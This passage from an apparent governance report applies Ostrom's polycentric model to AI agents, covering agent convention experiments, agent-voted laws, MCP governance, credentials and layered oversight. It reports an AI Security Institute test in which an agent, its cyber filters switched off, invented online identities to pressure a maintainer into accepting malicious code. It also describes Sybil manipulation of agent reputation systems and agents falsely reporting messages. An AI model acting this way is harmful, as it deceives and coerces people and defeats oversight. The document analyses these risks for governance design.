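| Kurshan and colleagues | Software at model, firm, regulator and auditor | The firm's ownership and the regulator's legal powers | Regulator over firm, firm over model; nothing for rival regulators | Blocks at the model and the firm can slow or isolate it | Earlier simulations of some parts; no test of the whole |
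| Ruan | Sixteen institutions in four groups | A constitution based on human values | Courts, with values ranked above markets | Suspension, removal and a human override | Ruan audited OpenClaw; most of the institutions do not exist |
| *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* | Five resources | The community that pools the resource | Quick, cheap local procedures | Only by refusing access to the resource | Examples exist for resources; it does not cover agents' conduct |

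### Which designs follow Ostrom

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* identifies collective choice as the principle that distinguishes a commons. The users of a commons have a say in its rules, whereas a firm's owners set its rules and a regulator's rules come from statute. A design can therefore have many layers without following Ostrom's model.

The community arrangements in that work meet this test by definition. Reid and colleagues' federated tier meets it if the participating organisations negotiate their agreement, but not if a marketplace operator sets the terms. Voluntary standards in the open tier meet it to the extent that their adopters can change them.

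Ruan's design resembles Ostrom's principles in its graduated sanctions, accessible courts and legislature for the people whom agents' behaviour affects. Ruan also wants an open process to define what each of the sixteen institutions should do. But the list of institutions comes from a general theory of society, whereas Ostrom started from cases.

Tomašev and colleagues and Kurshan and colleagues mainly impose layers of control from above. In the DeepMind design by Tomašev and colleagues, markets sit inside larger markets, but designers draw the boundaries to restrict agents' movement, and the traders do not write the rules. Kurshan and colleagues call their architecture decentralised, and its firms set policies of their own but cannot change a regulator's update. Monitoring also differs from Ostrom's account. Unlike the guards in a Spanish *huerta*, the overseers in these proposals answer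 to firms, regulators or other outside bodies. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from the participants.

Control from above can be the better choice when the victims are outside the group. For example, a regulator can act for traders who lose money to spoofing. But this kind of control depends on whoever runs the central infrastructure, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who captured that infrastructure could disable the safeguards.

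None of the five designs would simply let the purchasing agent's buying group make rules and have a larger body enforce them. Ruan's design comes closest, with an institution that would turn norms emerging among agents into formal procedures under human oversight. It is uncertain how many such norms would emerge. One study of Moltbook found that posts urging others to act were more likely to draw replies enforcing a norm, but another attributed this to how the site selects and displays posts. In addition, 93% of comments on Moltbook received no reply.

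## Groups of agents as rule-makers

A group of agents can form the lowest layer of nested authority only if it can make rules and larger bodies accept its right to do so. Having a convention is not enough. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that a group settles on although another would have served as well, such as when the agents in a buying group all come to write delivery dates with the day first. A rule is a stated requirement with a sanction, such as a quota on orders with a week's suspension for exceeding it. Authority is a recognised right to make rules. The buying group has authority if the firms behind it, and perhaps a court, accept that it may set quotas.

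### Conventions without a rule-maker

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents form conventions when nobody tells them to. The experiment repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24 running on the same model. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents had a record of their last five games, and their instructions did not mention a larger group.

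At first, partners rarely chose the same letter. Then one letter spread until every agent used it. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Even when single agents had no preference between two letters, groups settled on one of them more often than the other. This preference arose from how agents reacted to past games. After one particular sequence of two failures, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose the letter Q 45% of the time. After the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose M 85% of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen it 45% of the time. Imbalances like this build up as the agents play one another.

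Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn the convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. They tested the most easily swayed model in a group of 48, where 2% is a single agent. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have reproduced the known result from accounts of such games in their training data. They also thought agreement trivial when agents repeat whatever last worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models, when asked, described the game as having only two players. If agents had stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would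 have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. A stubborn minority could not have changed the outcome either. This is a good account of how the group reaches agreement, but it does not rule out that each agent's habits come from training, which may be why the models differ so much.

The size of a group also affects what it agrees on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to give each response after each possible history of play, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups on two of the models settled on "her" and groups on the other two settled on "his", although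 single agents of all four had nearly the same preferences. Testing one agent is therefore a poor way to predict what a thousand copies will settle on.

Each of these groups ran on a single model, and the models are now old. The game also leaves out the hard part of managing a shared resource, which is enforcing rules that people gain by breaking, such as a fishing quota. Once everyone in the game uses the same letter, nobody gains by using another, so the convention needs no enforcement.

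### Agents that write laws

GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, had no such rules. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and that the rest failed mostly because their agents didn't work out the long-term effects of their actions.

Later studies let agents make rules, some more binding than others. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had ten open-source models propose, justify and vote on laws, but the laws were never carried out. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents vote on a norm for their shared resource and may punish one another at some loss to themselves. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elect leaders who propose rules, but each agent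 still decides how much to harvest.

Rehm (2026) introduced binding laws in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. Five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needs seven fish a round. An agent that runs short uses its savings, and it drops out for good when they are gone. Agents can propose laws as short computer programs that limit catches, move savings or expel a member. Software tests each proposal and reports its effects, the agents vote, and laws that win a majority run automatically every round. Rehm presents this as a working version of collective choice, the third of Ostrom's principles.

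Each row below covers 40 runs, five with each of eight models. In the harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it yields 28 fish a round, enough for four of the five agents.

| Supply of fish | Arrangement | Runs that lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | No laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty | Majority vote | 75.0% |
| Just enough | No laws | 5.0% |
| Just enough | Majority vote | 5.0% |
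| Too little | No laws | 0% |
| Too little | Majority vote | 2.5% |
| Too little | Majority vote, models reason at length | 27.5% |
| Too little | One agent decides alone | 15.0% |
| Too little | Majority vote, group starts with a reserve | 27.5% |

Self-government seems to help when fish are plentiful, but the gain is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons. Under scarcity, self-government made no clear difference by itself. The benefit of longer reasoning may not carry over to other settings, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in games where members pay into a common fund.

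The agents did think of laws that could have saved the group. They often proposed expelling members, but when the test report named who would be expelled, only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Rehm then took one such law and varied when the expulsion would happen. Only 8.3% of votes were in favour when the expulsion was immediate and the ballot named the victim, compared with 54.7% when it would happen in a later round, so that the ballot named nobody. Most voters mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes, so they had not misunderstood the law.

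Whoever sets the terms of the vote therefore has much of the power. Rehm chose the majority rule, the test report and the list of things a law could change, and the agents could not change any of them. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment in which groups behaved differently under different rules for communicating, taking turns and leaving, although the agents and their preferences stayed the same. The researchers gave the agents in these experiments their authority to make rules.

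### The AI Village and agent-written tools

Outside the laboratory, agents have mainly produced conventions. The research group Sage runs the AI Village, where agents built on different companies' models work together in public with their own computers and long-term memory. It began with four agents and, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, had grown to 27.

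In March 2026 an organiser told the Village agents to contact agents elsewhere and left the method to them. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) reports that within half an hour they had set up three public code repositories with files that other agents' software could read to find them. They also signed up to agent directories and eventually talked with more than 15 outside agents. Reid and colleagues add that the Village agents revised their contact conventions when exchanges with outsiders ran into trouble.

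The work was also unreliable. The agents repeatedly reported messages to other projects that turned out not to exist, and only about 30% of the agents they found in directories had a working connection. A language model wrote the account itself, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

Outside agents did not have to use the Village's files, and the Village agents could not punish those that ignored the files. Authority inside the Village belongs to its human organisers. They set the goals, and AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* explains that they have occasionally retired agents that kept disrupting others.

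Agents may have more influence through the tools they write. A tool determines what the agents that use it can do and what information they must provide, and no one votes on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted about 177,000 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, up from around 5,000 a year earlier. Drawing on the institute's work, Reid and colleagues report that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

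*How are AI agents used?* (2026) bases this figure on labelled evidence of AI involvement in a tool's code repository. A programmer who uses a coding assistant can leave such evidence, so a label does not mean that an agent decided what the tool should do or chose to publish it. Some of the rise may also come from more frequent labelling. Even so, if fewer people read the code before publication, agents could come to depend on tools that nobody has properly checked.

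### One person with many votes

Agents on Moltbook post, comment and vote, and popular ones build up a reputation score, so it looks like a place where large numbers of agents could govern themselves. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of finding the site's database open to anyone, reports that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. One person could register millions of agents with a simple program, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Many accounts were probably idle, since a study that Ruan cites found only about 12% of more than 770,000 registered agents active.

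The number of owners matters because any system that gives each account one vote is open to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. If 100 firms each send one agent to a buying group, someone who registers another 101 agents has a majority. Reputation scores have the same weakness. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent registers several identities that praise one another, so a stranger checking its record finds what appear to be many satisfied partners. Agents can also use false identities to try to influence people. During an AISI test in July 2026, with the developers' cyber filters switched off, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Pinsent Masons reported that the maintainer refused.

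An attacker who wants to change a convention may not need a majority. In the most extreme case in the letter game, one stubborn agent in 48 was enough. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment on group debate in which a single persuasive adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Larger groups are not clearly safer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with size.

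The obvious defence is to tie every agent to a verified principal and count each principal once. This requires identity standards. Reid and colleagues point out that the usual proofs of identity, such as official documents and phone numbers, are hard to apply on a large scale.

Conventions can also be too hard to change. In the letter game, groups that agreed on the stronger letter generally kept it, and with one model it took two-thirds of the agents to change it. New agents on the internet likewise adopt the formats and habits they find, even after the agents that started them have gone. Messages might drift into a shorthand that people cannot read, with nobody responsible for stopping it. A group that benefits from an early convention could also capture shared infrastructure, for example by filling a tool registry or reputation system with entries that favour its members. Reid and colleagues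 stress that nobody has yet observed such capture at scale. Ruan argues for building institutions now, before agents' habits harden, but those who build early risk making their own mistakes hard to correct.

### Who bears the consequences

Ostrom's case for self-government assumes that rule-makers, like her fishers, live with the results. Rehm's agents often voted as if they had something to lose. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, supported its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when the test report named another agent and 3% of the time when it named the agent that wrote the law. But this apparent self-interest depended heavily on wording, unlike a fisher's need for food. When there was too little fish, agents accepted their own expulsion in 91% of votes with a sentence about duty to the community and in 2.5% with a sentence about self-interest.

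Defenders can reply that the principals bear the consequences. If a buying group adopts a bad quota, the company behind the purchasing agent runs out of parts, and it can give the agent new instructions or leave the group. People often delegate this way. A bad agreement may not hurt a trade association's negotiator personally, but it hurts the member firms, and they can replace the negotiator.

This works for a small group of firms that know one another and read what their agents agree to. It works less well if the agents change their rules faster than anyone checks them, because the company may notice the shortage without learning which vote caused it. A principal's share of the votes may also be out of proportion to what it stands to lose. A person with 88 agents on Moltbook has 88 votes but bears the consequences as one person. The model's developer, whose training influences how all the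 agents vote, may lose nothing.

The reply also makes the principals the rule-makers. If their losses justify the group's authority, they are the members that count, and the agents are their delegates. A buying group would then need the firms' consent to its rules, and each firm would have one vote, however many agents it sent. That would restore Ostrom's link between making rules and bearing their consequences, though outsiders would still have no vote.

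## Protocol foundations and standards bodies

Before the firms behind a buying group can apply rules to their agents' dealings, the agents need a common way to exchange messages. A technical protocol provides one, and the people who write it are also making rules. If the message format has no field for the name of an agent's principal, a supplier's software can't find it in the message. The format also determines which parts of a message a company can easily log and on what grounds the other side can refuse a request.

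MCP, the most common of these protocols, shows how this works. Its maintainers scheduled their largest revision so far for 28 July 2026.

### An order placed through MCP

Suppose the purchasing agent is buying valves through a marketplace that runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The agent connects to the server through another program, called a client. The steps below use an invented order to illustrate the revision, based on the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

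1. The client asks which tools the server offers. The server returns their names, what they do and which fields they accept.
2. The model chooses the ordering tool and fills in the fields. The company's own software can compare the order with a spending limit before anything leaves the company.
3. The client sends the request with two labels on the outside, one for the type of request and one for the tool. A gateway, meaning a checkpoint through which the traffic passes, can block every call to the ordering tool without opening the message.
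4. The server checks the request and rejects it if the labels and the contents disagree.
5. For a large order, the server can reply that it needs a confirmation, such as a yes to "Order 500 valves for $12,000?" The client collects the answer and sends the request again with the answer attached.
6. The server places the order and reports that it is complete.

A safety rule could be applied at several of these points. The company is best placed to apply a spending limit, because only the company knows what it authorised. The marketplace can set its own limit, or require confirmation and refuse clients that do not support it. A gateway can ordinarily read only which tool the agent is calling, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's list of changes includes a way to copy chosen details, such as the order's value, onto the outside of the message, where the gateway can read them.

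These checks depend heavily on the honesty of the agent's side. MCP requires a client to state its protocol version and what it can do, but only recommends that it identify itself, and its programmer can enter any name. The confirmation has a similar weakness, because the returned "yes" doesn't prove that a person gave it.

The revision improves record-keeping by setting out common identifiers that let companies follow one order through the client, the server and any further services, provided they keep the logs. It also removes the session number that used to tie an agent's requests together, so each request now stands alone. This makes a busy server easier to run, but a marketplace that wants to notice an agent splitting one large order into ten small ones has to link the requests itself, for example through the customer's account.

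The protocol has no general way for a server to tell an agent to stop. A server may send requests to the client only while handling one of the client's own requests, a rule that protects users from unexpected prompts. Clients can subscribe to notices from a server, but in the core protocol these concern changes to its tools, prompts and data. A marketplace that discovers a fault can therefore refuse the agent's next call, but it cannot send a standard message to halt the agent's work elsewhere.

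### How a change to MCP passes

Someone who wanted to add a halt message to the Model Context Protocol would have to write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Under the *SEP Guidelines*, the author first persuades a working group to sponsor the idea and builds a prototype. Proposals outside the project's current priorities wait longer and face a higher bar. If no group sponsors a proposal within 180 days, the maintainers close it, but the author can revive it later.

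A sponsored proposal goes to the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks. They consider whether the prototype works, whether the change would benefit the protocol's users, whether the community supports it and whether it fits the project's plans. They can accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments.

In the Model Context Protocol project, an accepted proposal becomes final only when its author has completed the wording and a working example, and a test exists that other software can run. The test has to cover every "must" and "should" in the proposal or include a reason for each one it omits. The project introduced the test requirement because programmers translate an English text into code, and two supposedly compliant software kits sometimes behaved differently. The kits do not have to include the halt message before it becomes final.

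According to its governance page, the Model Context Protocol project has eight Core Maintainers, two of whom are also Lead Maintainers. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers. Both work at Anthropic, so two employees of one AI developer have final authority over a protocol that its competitors use. Den Delimarsky became the second Lead Maintainer in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) also announced a new Core Maintainer from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

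The Model Context Protocol project tries to limit company influence by giving seats to individuals, who keep them when they change jobs. Its original proposal says this should prevent any one organisation from capturing the protocol. A company cannot claim a seat as its own, but a maintainer's employer still has an interest in the outcome. The Lead Maintainers must explain their reasons in public. Only they can propose a change to the governance rules, and it needs a two-thirds vote of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company.

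Removing a feature from MCP takes longer than refusing to add it. The July revision introduced a wait of at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. This gives companies time to adapt, but it also means that software relying on a risky feature can remain compliant during the wait.

### The Agentic AI Foundation and its members

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that houses many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. It began with three projects: Anthropic's MCP; goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. Its eight Platinum members at launch were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

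By October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation hosted ten projects (EconoTimes, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives*, 2026). These include the Agent-to-Agent protocol and OpenSandbox, Alibaba's software for running agents' tasks in isolation. The foundation's membership rose from 146 organisations in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) to 305 in October.

The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page lists the cost and benefits of each tier. Companies that do not yet belong to the Linux Foundation pay more.

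| Tier | Dues for Linux Foundation members | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; limited to eight and closed | A guaranteed board seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can nominate people for committees and chair working groups |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | Can propose working groups; no vote or board seat |

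The board sets the foundation's direction. It appointed a Technical Committee, which reviews new projects and has one representative from each Platinum member. Seven working groups, open to members of every tier, prepare proposals on subjects such as identity, security and agents that trade. MCP's own maintainers decide changes to the protocol, and none of these bodies votes on them.

### Whether the foundation is neutral

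Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, presents the foundation as neutral ground. His best example is MCP Apps, an addition that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and he says that MCP's move to the foundation made this possible. But the two rivals had already published a joint proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed, so the move did not bring them together, though it may have helped them finish the work. Nalley also has a stake in the foundation's success, since he chairs its board and works for AWS, a Platinum member.

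Other evidence for neutrality is stronger. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, and people outside the member companies can write proposals for MCP. The specification has an open licence, so a dissatisfied group can copy it and develop its own version. This discourages the maintainers from openly favouring one firm, though a rival version would be of little use if the major AI products kept using the original.

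Critics who think paying members shape the rules can point to the table above. According to an earlier version of the Agentic AI Foundation's membership page, Platinum members were offered influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. The eight original Platinum members still hold the only guaranteed seats, and no newcomer can buy one. Dues do not buy a vote on MCP itself. Companies gain influence there by employing engineers with the time and skill to become maintainers, which large companies can most easily afford.

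Membership has grown, but this influence has not spread evenly. Writing for the foundation, Pineda (2026) admits in *A Stronger Voice* that members with useful experience often could not see how to contribute it. Associate members can join discussions but have no vote in the foundation. They include the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, and, since October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

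Both claims are therefore partly right. The foundation is fairly neutral among large technology companies, since each can stop the others from controlling it, but less neutral between those companies and everyone else. It falls short of Ostrom's third principle, under which most people subject to the rules can help change them, because smaller firms have a limited say and a shopper cheated by an agent has none. Even so, the large companies need not oppose a halt message. It would add work and could interrupt paying customers, but a serious incident would damage every firm that sells agents.

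### Other bodies that write standards for agents

MCP relies on older standards for the web, logging in and signing data. The organisations responsible for those standards have also begun working on agents, each in the area it knows best.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's basic protocols, set up a working group in 2025 on how automated visitors can prove their identity to websites. The visiting program signs its requests, so a site doesn't have to guess from the program's behaviour whether it is an ordinary browser. This could help with disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity, but only if the agent's supplier chooses to sign its requests.

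The OpenID Foundation, whose standards are behind many "sign in with" buttons, published a white paper called *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. It argued that existing login standards work reasonably well for an agent inside one organisation, but less well when agents cross from one organisation to another or pass tasks to other agents.

| Body | Who decides | Work relevant to agents | Legal force |
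|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Individual engineers, by rough consensus | Signed requests from automated visitors | None by itself |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Member organisations; open groups for early ideas | Signed digital credentials; a community group on agent protocols | None by itself; community reports are not W3C standards |
| OpenID Foundation | Its members | Login and delegation | None by itself; companies can have products certified |
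| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how organisations manage AI | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| NIST | The US government | An initiative on agent standards, begun in 2026 | Mostly guidance; some standards bind federal agencies |

A standard can acquire legal force after it is published. A customer can write it into a contract, a regulator can require it, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. It can comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method meets those requirements.

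Dividing the work among standards bodies is useful because experts on login systems do not have to become experts on factory audits. But it also lets a company take a proposal to whichever body is most receptive. A supplier could also satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's procedures, while its agents send requests that do not identify anyone.

### Credentials without a trusted issuer

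When a person lets an app read their calendar, the calendar service usually uses OAuth to give the app a token that grants access only to what the person has approved. Developers normally register their apps with the service in advance, so the service has some idea of who they are. MCP, however, connects agents to servers whose operators may never have heard of those agents. Nalley warns that without advance registration, malicious programs can more easily trick users into granting access.

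The preferred method in the July revision of MCP is a partial remedy. The developer publishes a description of the client at a web address, which serves as the client's identifier. This shows a server that whoever controls the website vouches for the software, but not which company this particular copy of the agent works for or what that company has authorised it to buy.

The W3C's verifiable credentials are one format for such information. An issuer can sign a statement that the purchasing agent may spend up to $10,000 on its company's behalf. The agent shows the statement to a supplier, whose software can check that the issuer signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the issuer was honest or careful.

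The supplier therefore needs a reason to trust the issuer. A statement signed by the company itself may satisfy a supplier that already knows the company, but it gives other suppliers little reason to trust it. A bank, a business registry or a marketplace could confirm who the company is, but none of them issues agent credentials that suppliers everywhere accept. Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the remaining gaps. A general format for credentials does not specify what every agent has to disclose.

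### How Let's Encrypt solved this for websites

Websites once had a similar problem. To encrypt its connection to a site, a browser first needs a certificate, a signed statement linking the site's name to its encryption key. Without one, an impostor could pose as the site. For years, certificates usually cost money and took some manual work to install, so many small sites didn't have them.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015 and made certificates free and automatic. A program on the web server requests a certificate for the site's domain. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a file at a particular address on that site. If the file appears, the applicant evidently controls the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate without anyone filling in a form. The same program renews the certificate before it expires.

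Nobody has a reason to accept a new certificate issuer's signature, so Let's Encrypt had IdenTrust, an established issuer, vouch for it. Browsers already accepted IdenTrust, so they accepted the new certificates too. Browser makers later added Let's Encrypt to their lists of trusted issuers. In 2019 the IETF published Let's Encrypt's method as a standard, which allowed other issuers to offer the same automatic service. Hundreds of millions of websites now use Let's Encrypt certificates.

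An agent issuer could copy much of this by charging nothing, automating renewal and relying on the reputation of an established institution. Deciding what to check is harder. Let's Encrypt confirms only that an applicant controls a website's name, which a machine can test in seconds, for example by looking for a file on the site. A supplier dealing with the purchasing agent wants to know who will pay and whether the order is within the agent's authority, and a test like that can't prove that a manager has approved the purchase.

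Suppliers might also expect too much from such a credential. A fraudulent shop can obtain a valid certificate, because the certificate shows only that the visitor has reached the site named in the address bar. An agent credential would likewise help an injured party find the principal, but it would not make the agent's behaviour safe.

The web also had a few browser makers that decided which issuers to trust for nearly all users. Agents connect through many clients and servers, and their operators have no common list of trusted issuers.

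### Why withdrawing a credential is hard

When one provider handles every login, it can close an agent's account and the agent's next request will fail everywhere. If the agent instead carries a signed credential, a supplier can check it without contacting the issuer, which keeps the issuer from seeing every transaction. But the agent still has its copy after the issuer withdraws approval, and the signature remains valid until the credential expires.

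The issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials, but this protects only suppliers that consult an up-to-date copy. For website certificates, these lists grew long, so browsers began checking individual certificates with the issuer. These checks revealed which sites people visited. Browsers also generally connected anyway if no answer came, so an attacker who could block the answer could keep using a revoked certificate. Let's Encrypt initially supported these checks, began publishing lists for website certificates as well in 2022, and has relied on the lists alone since it ended support for the checks in August 2025.

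Short credential lifetimes reduce the dependence on revocation lists, and Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last about six days. If the purchasing agent's credential lasts 24 hours and the issuer refuses to renew it, the agent can keep presenting it for up to 24 hours. A one-hour credential cuts that maximum to an hour but needs 24 times as many renewals. It also makes every agent depend on the issuer's computers, so a long outage would disable the honest agents along with the rogue one.

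When credentials come from several issuers, an agent that loses one may obtain another elsewhere unless the issuers share information about its principal. If the agent has handed part of its task to other agents, the withdrawal of its credential has to reach them as well.

MCP's rules illustrate the trade-off. Under the July revision, a client must not use login details from one authorisation service with another. This limits the damage if someone steals the details or sends them to the wrong place. But if the purchasing agent deals with twelve suppliers that each run their own service, its company may have to withdraw access twelve times.

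### What a standard cannot do when adoption is voluntary

If the maintainers accepted the halt message into MCP, software kits would have to include it, and each operator would have to install the new version and connect the message to something that stops the agent. Without that connection, a client could acknowledge the message correctly and carry on.

The project's tests cannot rule this out, because they check whether software follows the specification under test conditions, not what a company does with its own copy afterwards. The open licence allows anyone to modify the protocol, and nobody needs the foundation's permission to run a server.

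The strongest pressure to support halt messages comes from the services that agents deal with. MCP lets a server reject a client that uses an unsupported version or lacks a required capability. If the largest marketplaces rejected every agent that could not receive a halt message, most agent suppliers would soon add that capability. However, the first marketplace to do this would lose some business, and an agent could still gain access by falsely declaring the capability.

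Even universal adoption by MCP users would leave other routes open. The purchasing agent could order its valves through the marketplace's ordinary website, filling in the form with a web browser as Perplexity's agent does on Amazon, without sending the marketplace any MCP messages.

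## The argument for many centres of authority over one

A government could settle the question of the halt message by ordering every marketplace, developer and website on its territory to support it. Anyone who prefers polycentric authority has to explain why rules for agents should not generally come from one body in this way. The argument has four premises:

1. People close to an activity know things about it that a distant authority does not.
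2. Bodies that try different rules side by side can compare the results and learn from them.
3. Where authorities overlap, one can stop a harmful act that another has missed.
4. A single authority can make mistakes, fall under the influence of the firms it regulates or abuse its power, and everyone under it then suffers.

If all four hold, several partly independent authorities should govern agents better than one. But any of the four can fail while the others hold. For example, a marketplace may know its customers very well and still be useless as a backup for any other authority.

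### Local knowledge

Fishers who have worked the same waters for years understand them fairly well, because they could not make a living otherwise. In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom adds that they quickly notice when the fish get smaller or the mix of species changes. They know which neighbours they can trust. They also bear the burden of monitoring, so they tend to choose rules that nobody can break without being seen.

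Sah (1991) makes a similar point about organisations in general. Each person has only part of the available information and can process only so much, but a group may overcome both limits by dividing the work and exchanging information suitably.

The people who run a marketplace for industrial parts may know that factories buy large numbers of valves before their annual maintenance, but an official in a national ministry who saw a purchasing agent's order for 500 valves could not tell whether it was normal.

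Some dangers are hard to detect locally, however. If an agent buys the ingredients of a dangerous chemical from five marketplaces, each one sees a single harmless purchase. Ostrom accepts that purely local bodies often lack scientific information and cannot manage a resource that extends far beyond their boundaries. Her remedy is to nest them within larger units, where universities and research stations pass their findings down to local users, who combine these with what they already know.

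This remedy suits fisheries better than agents, because knowledge of agents goes out of date sooner. Soon after a marketplace learns how agents built on one model behave, its customers may switch to another model. Its knowledge of the valve trade lasts longer, so it can judge whether an order is unusual more reliably than it can judge whether the agent placing the order is safe.

### Trying different rules

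The second premise starts from how hard it is to find good rules. Rules can be combined in so many ways that nobody can work out the best combination in advance, and Ostrom therefore treats every change of rules as an experiment that may fail. A single authority experiments on its whole territory at once. It usually takes a long time to change course, and it has no neighbouring area under different rules to compare its results with.

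Suppose three marketplaces require a person to confirm orders above $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000 respectively. After a year they can compare how much fraud each suffered and how many legitimate orders each delayed. The marketplace with the worst record can copy one of the others.

The comparison may mislead them, though. Fraudsters will probably prefer the marketplace with the $20,000 limit, so its losses will partly reflect who uses it. Marketplaces also have a commercial reason not to disclose fraud. A single authority can run trials too, by randomly assigning different limits to different regions, which would give it better evidence than three competitors are likely to collect.

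Defenders can answer that an authority testing its own policy has reasons to declare success, and that it will normally want one rule for everybody after the trial. Ostrom also suggests that associations of local bodies can spread the results. These answers have some force, but they assume that somebody gets the marketplaces to report fraud honestly and in the same form. Ostrom also notes that where conditions vary widely, a failed experiment can be so damaging that users stop experimenting with new rules.

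### Why splitting up a coast reduces the risk of disaster

Ostrom illustrates the value of several authorities with the example of a coast with a series of fisheries, where every rule change has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If one agency governs the whole coast, a change has a one-in-ten chance of failing everywhere. If three independent authorities each govern a stretch, rules fail along the whole coast only when all three authorities' changes fail at the same time. Her article gives this chance as 1 in 100, but three independent chances of 1 in 10 multiply to 1 in 1,000.

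Dividing the coast among three authorities guards against failure everywhere at once, which is all Ostrom claims. On average a tenth of the coast still gets bad rules, and the chance that at least one stretch gets them rises from 10% to 27.1%. Her argument also requires the fisheries to be "relatively separable", so that a collapse in one leaves the others with fish.

Agent marketplaces meet this condition only for some kinds of harm. A badly designed refund rule hurts the customers of the marketplace that adopted it. But if one marketplace admits an agent that spreads malicious software, the victims may be anywhere. Because a single failure is enough to cause that kind of harm, the 27.1% matters more than the 1 in 1,000.

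### Several checks on the same act

Overlapping authorities can also examine the same act in turn. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that such duplication, which government reformers saw as waste, could make an administration far more reliable. He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that enough redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's claim that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring geometric increases in reliability, meaning that each extra check multiplies the protection.

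Whether this is true depends on what happens when the checks disagree. Suppose the company, the model developer and the marketplace each check the purchasing agent's orders, and each misses a harmful order with probability *p* = 0.1, independently of whether the others miss it.

Under cumulative approval, an order must pass every layer. A harmful order succeeds only if all *n* layers miss it, which has probability *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that a single layer misses it. If *p* is 0.1, the probability that the order succeeds is 0.001 with three layers and 0.0001 with four.

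Under alternative approval, permission from any one layer is enough. The harmful order fails only if every layer catches it, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With three layers this is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, almost three times the risk with a single layer. With ten it is about 0.65. This is the opposite of Landau's rule, because each additional authority is another chance for the order to be approved.

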